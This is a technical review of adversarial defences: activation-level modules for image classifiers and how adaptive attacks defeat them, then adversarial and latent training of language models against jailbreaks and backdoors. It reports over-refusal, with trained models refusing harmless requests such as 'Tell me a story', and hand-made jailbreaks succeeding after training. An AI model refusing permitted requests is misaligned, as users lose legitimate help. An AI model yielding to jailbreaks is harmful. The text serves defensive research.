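Most activations lie near the mean and carry little information, so flattening them barely reduces clean accuracy. Flattening is also meant to erase the small changes an attacker makes there. With μ = 0.5 and T = 0.1, an attack that moves an activation from 0.47 to 0.53 leaves the output at 0.5. But moving an activation from 0.59 to 0.61 changes the output from 0.5 to 0.61, more than five times the original change. The gradient is also zero inside the flat band, so the operator can mask gradients.

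RobustBench lists MeanSparse on two CIFAR-10 networks and one CIFAR-100 network. The last column shows robust accuracy when the attack used BPDA to get gradients through the MeanSparse operator.

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, BPDA attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
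| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three networks gained one to two points under AutoAttack, but fell below their starting points once the attack took the operator into account. For two of them, the deficits were 0.6 and 0.4 points, which could reflect the extra attacks used on the MeanSparse versions. The RaWideResNet's deficit of 2.1 points is harder to explain that way, and suggests that the jumps at the edges of the band do some harm.

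### A3: amplify in training, attenuate in use

The most recent of these modules is Activation Amplification and Attenuation (A3), which Gonçalves and colleagues published in June 2026. It goes after the last block of a ResNet-18. A learned matrix turns the channel averages into a mask m, with a value near 1 or 0 for each channel c. The module adds up the absolute activations in each channel to get a_c, and computes

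s₁ = Σ a_c and s₂ = Σ a_c · m_c,

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁).

So s₁ is the total activation and s₂ is the part in masked channels. The scaling factor is f for masked channels and 1 − f for the others:

Scale = f · m + (1 − f) · (1 − m)

The network can then attenuate or amplify its activations z with the same numbers:

z_att = z · (1 − Scale) and z_amp = z · (1 + Scale)

For example, if the total is 1,000 and the masked channels account for 100 of it, f is about 0.67. Attenuation multiplies the masked channels by 0.33 and the others by 0.67, so the masked channels shrink by half relative to the rest.

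At test time, the network makes its predictions from z_att. The amplified version serves only as a negative example during training. One loss penalises the network when its error on attacked images is higher with attenuation than with amplification. Another pulls the attenuated logits of clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from the amplified logits.

The mask seems to select channels that the network doesn't need. When Gonçalves and colleagues removed the masked channels, clean accuracy was 85.04%, slightly above the full module's 84.37%. When they kept only the masked channels, it fell to 32.40%.

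#### Which gains survive AutoAttack?

Their paper also has the broadest comparison of these modules. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| With CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| With CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% |
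| With FSR | 82.78% | 51.45% | 45.92% |
| With A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Every module appears to help under PGD, but under AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS score below the network they were supposed to improve, and A3's gain shrinks from 9.5 points to 3.0. Four other recent add-ons in the same comparison scored between 45.42% and 46.21%.

Gonçalves and colleagues also found evidence of where A3's gain comes from by training a network with the module and then switching it off for testing, so that the activations passed through unchanged.

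| Attack | A3 off | A3 on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step PGD | 51.56% | 58.66% | 7.10 |
| 100-step PGD | 48.87% | 57.01% | 8.14 |
| C&W | 51.62% | 52.33% | 0.71 |
| AutoAttack | 46.72% | 47.28% | 0.56 |

The rescaling seems to add seven or eight points of accuracy against the two PGD attacks, which use cross-entropy, but almost none against C&W, which uses the gap between logits. This suggests the module mainly hinders attacks that use cross-entropy. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was still 45.92% even when the activations were amplified, which should help the attacker.

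With the module switched off, accuracy under AutoAttack is 46.72%, still 2.4 points above adversarial training alone, so most of the three-point gain remains. A3 is therefore better understood as a change to training whose extra losses make the weights somewhat more robust, rather than as a filter that removes perturbations at test time. The AutoAttack result is more believable than the PGD result, though less impressive.

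#### Has anyone attacked A3 itself?

Gonçalves and colleagues checked for gradient masking in three ways. Robust accuracy fell as they gave PGD more steps, up to 200, and as they raised the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 64/255. The black-box Square Attack was less successful than AutoAttack's three white-box attacks. These results rule out the crudest forms of gradient masking, but the checks are generic, and the paper reports no attack designed for A3.

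Such an attack could target the mask, as the successful attack on CAS targeted its module. The formula for the mask includes random noise, so if that noise stays active at test time, the attack should average over it. MeanSparse lost between 2.2 and 3.1 points when an attack took its operator into account. A similar loss would erase most of A3's gain, though A3 is smoother than MeanSparse and has no flat band to hide gradients.

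### Detecting the mark instead of removing it

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and rejects suspicious images. Yun and colleagues built one on their finding that an attack's perturbation often grows unusually at a few steps in the network. In use, there is no clean copy of the image to compare with, so the detector cannot measure that growth directly and checks for two kinds of inconsistency instead.

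For the first, small networks R_k learn from clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from the last hidden layer. If z_k is the output of layer k and z_L that of the last hidden layer, the reconstruction error is

e_k(x) = ‖z_k(x) − R_k(z_L(x))‖².

The score is high when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. The second test applies mild, learned transformations to the image and compares the resulting change in the output with the change in the hidden activations. The detector combines the two scores and sets its threshold using only clean images, so it needs no attack examples in advance.

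The defence works very well against attackers who ignore it. On CIFAR-10, a random attacked image scored higher than a random clean one 99.99% of the time for AutoAttack and 95.95% of the time for Square Attack.

Yun and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. The attack minimised

−L(x + δ, y) + λ · score(x + δ),

which raises the classification loss L and lowers the detector's score at the same time. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong and the detector let it through. With the threshold set to refuse 5% of clean images, the system withstood the attack on only 20.72–23.39% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Refusing a quarter of clean images raised this to 44.48–54.32%. That is better than two earlier detectors, which managed about 19% at the same rate of false alarms, but few users would accept a classifier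 that turns away one ordinary photograph in four.

When an adversarially trained classifier replaced the ordinary one, the figure at 5% false alarms rose to 93.32–93.57%. This is not comparable with the 73.71% at the top of RobustBench, because it counts refused images as successes and leaves out images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. It may still reflect a real advantage, because the attacker has to fool the classifier without having the image refused, and these goals conflict. In a sample of 1,000 attacked images, the direction that raised the classification loss nearly always raised the reconstruction score too.

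The attack may have been too weak to show whether the defence holds up. Yun and colleagues tried λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and in both experiments the attack did the most damage, on average, at the largest value. A larger λ might well do more. They note that they did not test better optimisation against the detector, repeated restarts or stronger query attacks. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors in 2017, which is a reason to run those tests before relying on the 93%.

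Detectors can also reject too many ordinary images if those images change after the threshold is set, for instance because of a new camera. In five tests, recalibrating on clean images from the new source brought false alarms back to between 4.50% and 5.36%, but someone has to notice the change and collect the images.

### What survives

None of the activation defences tested here holds up without adversarial training. When they are combined with it, the gains that remain under AutoAttack are a few points at most. A3 adds 3.0 points to a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training, 2.3 with TRADES and 1.4 with MART. On a WideResNet-34-10, Gonçalves and colleagues measured gains of 3.4, 2.1 and 2.1. These gains are unlikely to all be chance, because they are consistent across training methods.

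Simpler changes to training can improve robustness as much. In Bai and colleagues' AutoAttack appendix, using the best checkpoint of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 instead of the last one raised accuracy by 4.7 points without any added module. Pan and Yao gained about six points by averaging the weights. If A3's training losses mainly reduce overfitting, as CIFS appears to, A3's gain might shrink or vanish when combined with either method.

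Nearly all of these modules have also been tested only on modest networks trained without synthetic data. The exception is MeanSparse, which has been applied to some of the strongest networks on the leaderboard, but a suitable attack eliminated any robustness it added to them.

The observations behind the defences could still be correct despite this record. Attacks may well work through rarely used channels, as Bai and colleagues found, even if scaling those channels down doesn't stop them. When a defence suppresses some channels, an attacker can look for a perturbation that uses others, and a correction based on the network's own prediction fails whenever that prediction is wrong.

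### A convincing test

The re-evaluations point to what a new activation defence should have to survive:

1. An attack on the complete network, with gradients that pass through the module. The attacker uses BPDA for any step that jumps or goes flat, and averages over any randomness.
2. An attack on the module alone, and on mixtures of the module's loss and the final loss. The tester keeps widening the range of mixtures until the attack stops improving.
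3. At least one loss based on the gap between logits as well as cross-entropy.
4. Adversarial examples built for the same network with the module switched off. Attacks of this kind exposed the neural ODE block on RobustBench, and they take little extra work.

An image should count as robust only if it survives all of these attacks. The network without the module should be attacked just as thoroughly, and it should use the same rule for choosing the final version, along with weight averaging if that is now standard. Several training runs of each network would show whether a difference of one point could be due to chance. At least one comparison should use a large network trained on synthetic images.

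Most of this would be easy to do for A3, because the module is small, adding 0.27 million parameters to a ResNet-18's 11.17 million, and the code is public. The most informative experiment would be to add the module to a network with averaged weights, which already scores about 50%, and check whether the module still adds two or three points.

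## Does adversarial training lead for language models too?

Papers on language models make a weaker claim than papers on images. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, call adversarial training "one of the most effective defenses", and Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, describe it in almost the same words. The experiments support this weaker claim. They show that adversarial training makes small language models much harder to manipulate, but not that it works better than other kinds of protection.

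### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can raise a colour value in an image by 1/255 but can't change a word by a similarly tiny amount. A gradient may show which direction to move in, but there is usually no token at the point it leads to. Attacks on text therefore have to search through combinations of tokens. An attacker who adds just 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences to choose from.

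Researchers also haven't agreed on a perturbation budget for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that image researchers limit the change because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog isn't an interesting attack. A harmful answer from a language model is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so researchers usually let the attacker write any prompt. Some also let the attacker retrain the model.

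Failure is also harder to define. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful output despite its safety training, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers mostly use another language model to judge. These judges make mistakes. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, checked their judge's results by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it counted as successful may have failed. A model that refuses every request would also get a perfect safety score, so a fair test has to check that models still answer ordinary requests.

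### Perturbing the hidden layers of image networks

Most recent adversarial training for language models perturbs numbers inside the network instead of searching over text. The idea comes from image classification. Szegedy's group reported in 2013 that perturbing hidden layers improved ordinary accuracy more than perturbing the input, but Goodfellow and colleagues got inconsistent results. Training could make a perturbation of fixed size less effective by making the network's activations larger. A change of 0.1 is 10% of an activation of 1, but only 0.1% of an activation of 100. Perturbing the last hidden layer worked badly because the single linear layer after it has little capacity to learn to resist the perturbation.

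In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan, Chellappa and colleagues (2018) perturbed many layers with little extra computation. Training already computes a gradient at every layer, so they stored the signs of these gradients for one batch of images and used them to perturb the activations for the next. The table shows the accuracy of a VGG network on CIFAR-10, on clean images and under two sizes of FGSM attack.

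| Training | Clean | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.4% | 67.5% | 34.7% |
| FGSM on the input | 88.7% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| Stored gradients on hidden layers | 91.2% | 88.0% | 68.4% |

Perturbing hidden layers raised clean accuracy, while perturbing the input gave more protection against the larger attack. Both robustness figures are probably too high, since FGSM is a weak test.

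### Training on perturbed embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers can change by any amount, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. Researchers were already using this approach with text classifiers, and *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) compared it with training on altered text for sentiment analysis.

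Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, applied the method to models that write text. Each training example has a harmful request x, a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ. PGD looks for a perturbation δ of the request's embeddings e(x) that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible, with each token's embedding moving by at most ε. Training then lowers

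−log p(y | e(x) + δ) + log p(ŷ | e(x) + δ) − log p(y′ | x′),

where x′ and y′ are an ordinary request and its answer. The first two terms make the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely under attack. The third preserves the model's usefulness. This differs from the usual min-max objective in that the attack aims for one particular bad answer instead of the highest possible loss. They call the method continuous adversarial training (CAT). A variant, CAPO, compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model, so it doesn't need the ordinary requests.

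CAT takes far less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on text attacks. R2D2 uses 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to build one adversarial example, while CAT uses 10 of each. A single weight update for a model with 7 billion parameters took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Under one automated attack, a model trained with R2D2 gave harmful answers to 40% of the requests, compared with 10% for a similar model trained with CAT. None of their main attacks succeeded against a small model trained with CAPO, though one attack still worked often against two of the CAT models. CAPO didn't improve robustness when they ran it without the perturbations, so the gain came from the adversarial part of the training.

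They also found that the R2D2 model refused harmless requests such as "Tell me a story", which had the same grammar as the harmful requests in its training data. Standard knowledge tests had not revealed this because they don't use the chat format in which the model learned to refuse.

#### Why should this protect against real text?

The perturbations are far too small to turn one word into another. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length, whereas two token embeddings of equal length at right angles are about 141% of that length apart. Protection against word changes therefore has to extend well beyond the training budget. In image classifiers, robust accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows.

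Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a text attack. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the p-value they report, 0.0075, is what a correlation of this size would give with only four models.

Fu and Wang help explain in theory why training on perturbed embeddings also protects against attacks on real inputs. They study a simplified transformer that learns to solve linear regression problems from examples in its prompt, and an attacker who alters the last few examples. They prove an upper limit on the model's error under attack, which falls as training allows larger embedding perturbations. However, their transformer is linear, unlike real ones. The theory also suggests avoiding very large and very small singular values in the embedding table. In tests on six real models, penalising the spread of these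 values gave a better balance of robustness and usefulness.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training perturbs activations deeper in the model. If f is the part of the network before the chosen layer and g is the part after it, the objective is

min_θ E[ max_(‖δ‖≤ε) L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wanted to protect models against failures that developers hadn't thought of. Deeper layers represent more abstract concepts, so a small change there might trigger a failure even if nobody knows which input would cause it. But some of these changes could never result from a real input, so training against them may be wasted effort.

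They first tried latent training on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with eight planted backdoors. They fine-tuned the network on clean data while perturbing its activations, then tested it with 18 kinds of attack that it hadn't seen in training. Latent training gave better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than perturbing the input, which left most versions of the network more vulnerable to the new attacks than before.

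The results for language were less consistent. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, latent training improved the trade-off by only about 1% more than embedding-space training. With Llama-2-7B-chat, latent training was better at removing backdoors on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings made the backdoors stronger. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They also found that the method's performance depends heavily on the choice of layer, and that there is no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

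#### Aiming at a particular failure

In those experiments, the attack just raised the loss. Sheshadri and colleagues instead aimed it at a specific harmful answer, as CAT does. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit, and only at the prompt's token positions. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, a model already trained to refuse harmful requests. In the table, "refusal training" means further fine-tuning on safe and harmful answers without perturbations, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

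| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Success of five jailbreak attacks | 8.9–48.8% | 1.0–14.3% | 0.0–6.8% |

The perturbations made the model clearly more robust than refusal training alone, but lowered its MMLU score by about 2.6 points. However, the last column combines embedding and latent perturbations, so it doesn't show how much perturbing the deeper layers helped. On Llama-2-7B-chat, perturbing embeddings alone already reduced every attack's success rate to 4.3% or less, which left little room for improvement.

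The combined method needed over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes than R2D2. Sheshadri and colleagues still jailbroke the Llama-3 model by hand.

### Results from 2026

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replaced the usual plain average of losses across training examples with a weighted one. Their method, WARDEN, weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/t), so harder examples count for more. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight at t = 1 and 55% at t = 10. WARDEN adjusts t during training.

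They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 40 HarmBench requests. These are the average success rates for Zephyr-7B over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. MixAT is a 2025 method that trains on both text attacks and embedding perturbations.

| Training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85.6% |
| CAT, published model | 5.0% |
| CAT, retrained by Zhang and colleagues | 7.5% |
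| CAT with WARDEN | 3.9% |
| MixAT | 1.25% |
| MixAT with WARDEN | 0.0% |

The drop from 85.6% to single figures is large enough to trust, but the differences between the adversarial methods are too small to rank them reliably. Two models trained with plain CAT differ by 2.5 points, which is more than the gap between the better one and CAT with WARDEN. Even if an attack fails on all 40 requests, its true success rate could still be about 7%.

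WARDEN helped more where the original method had left a larger weakness. For Mistral-7B, it reduced average attack success against CAPO from 44.1% to 20.6%. But one version of Llama-3-8B that resisted every attack answered only 65% of harmless requests. This is like lost clean accuracy in an image classifier, but a language model can also be unhelpful in many ways that a test of 40 simple requests can't measure.

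He, Lin and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for latent training. They calculate that eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of it. They built the perturbations on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward units removed, and trained only a small correction to one layer's activations. Together these changes reduced computation by 29.6%, with a moderate loss of robustness. They used language models as classifiers, which is closer to image classification than open-ended writing is, because the task has definite labels.

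In the same experiments, correcting the activations of only the last token gave poor protection, because attention carries the perturbation from earlier tokens. Corrections in late layers were also generally ineffective, which fits the finding in image networks that a perturbation becomes hard to repair once it has passed through many layers.

Researchers are also applying latent training to new problems. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) uses 66 statements about personality traits that don't mention harm, instead of the 500 to 4,500 harmful examples used in earlier work. The researchers hope that a model whose character stays stable under perturbation will also refuse harmful requests it never saw in training. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses latent training to stop models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from leaking private information.

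### Is it better than separate classifiers?

A developer can instead add a second model that checks prompts, answers or both, and blocks anything that looks harmful. This leaves the main model's abilities untouched, and the developer can update the checker separately. But the checker adds computation to every request, may block harmless ones, and offers no protection if someone runs a downloadable model without it.

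Rando and colleagues list such classifiers alongside adversarial training and random changes to the prompt as the main defences. They argue that none of them gives security that researchers can quantify, and that the first evaluations of some were too optimistic. The experiments above compare adversarial training with undefended models, refusal training and other versions of adversarial training, but not with separate classifiers, so they don't rank these defences.

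HarmBench is widely used, but it doesn't settle the question because scores depend on which requests, attacks and judge a team chooses. Rando and colleagues warn that an output filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still be ineffective where the judge fails. In 2025, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues were still calling for standard benchmarks and public leaderboards like those image researchers have (*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*).

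A developer can also use both defences, and the classifier may itself need adversarial training, since attackers can try to fool it too.

### How much of the image result carries over?

The basic method of adversarial training carries over well to language models. Training on perturbations chosen to cause failure protects them better than training on the same data without perturbations, even against text attacks they never saw in training. But the strongest evidence for adversarial training on images was that other defences failed against strong attacks, and automated text attacks are not yet strong enough to test defences this way.

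AutoAttack fools undefended image classifiers almost every time, but in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the strongest automated attack on the original Llama-2-7B-chat succeeded only 27.7% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues point out that people still find jailbreaks that automated attacks miss, and that combining human-designed attacks with automated search has reached success rates near 100%. A low success rate after adversarial training may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a robust model.

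They suggest starting with narrower problems, testing one kind of harm at a time on openly available models. Researchers could then compare adversarial training with separate classifiers under the same attacks, with the same limit on how many harmless requests each may refuse. The comparison should also include larger models, since the text-generation experiments described here used models with at most 9 billion parameters.
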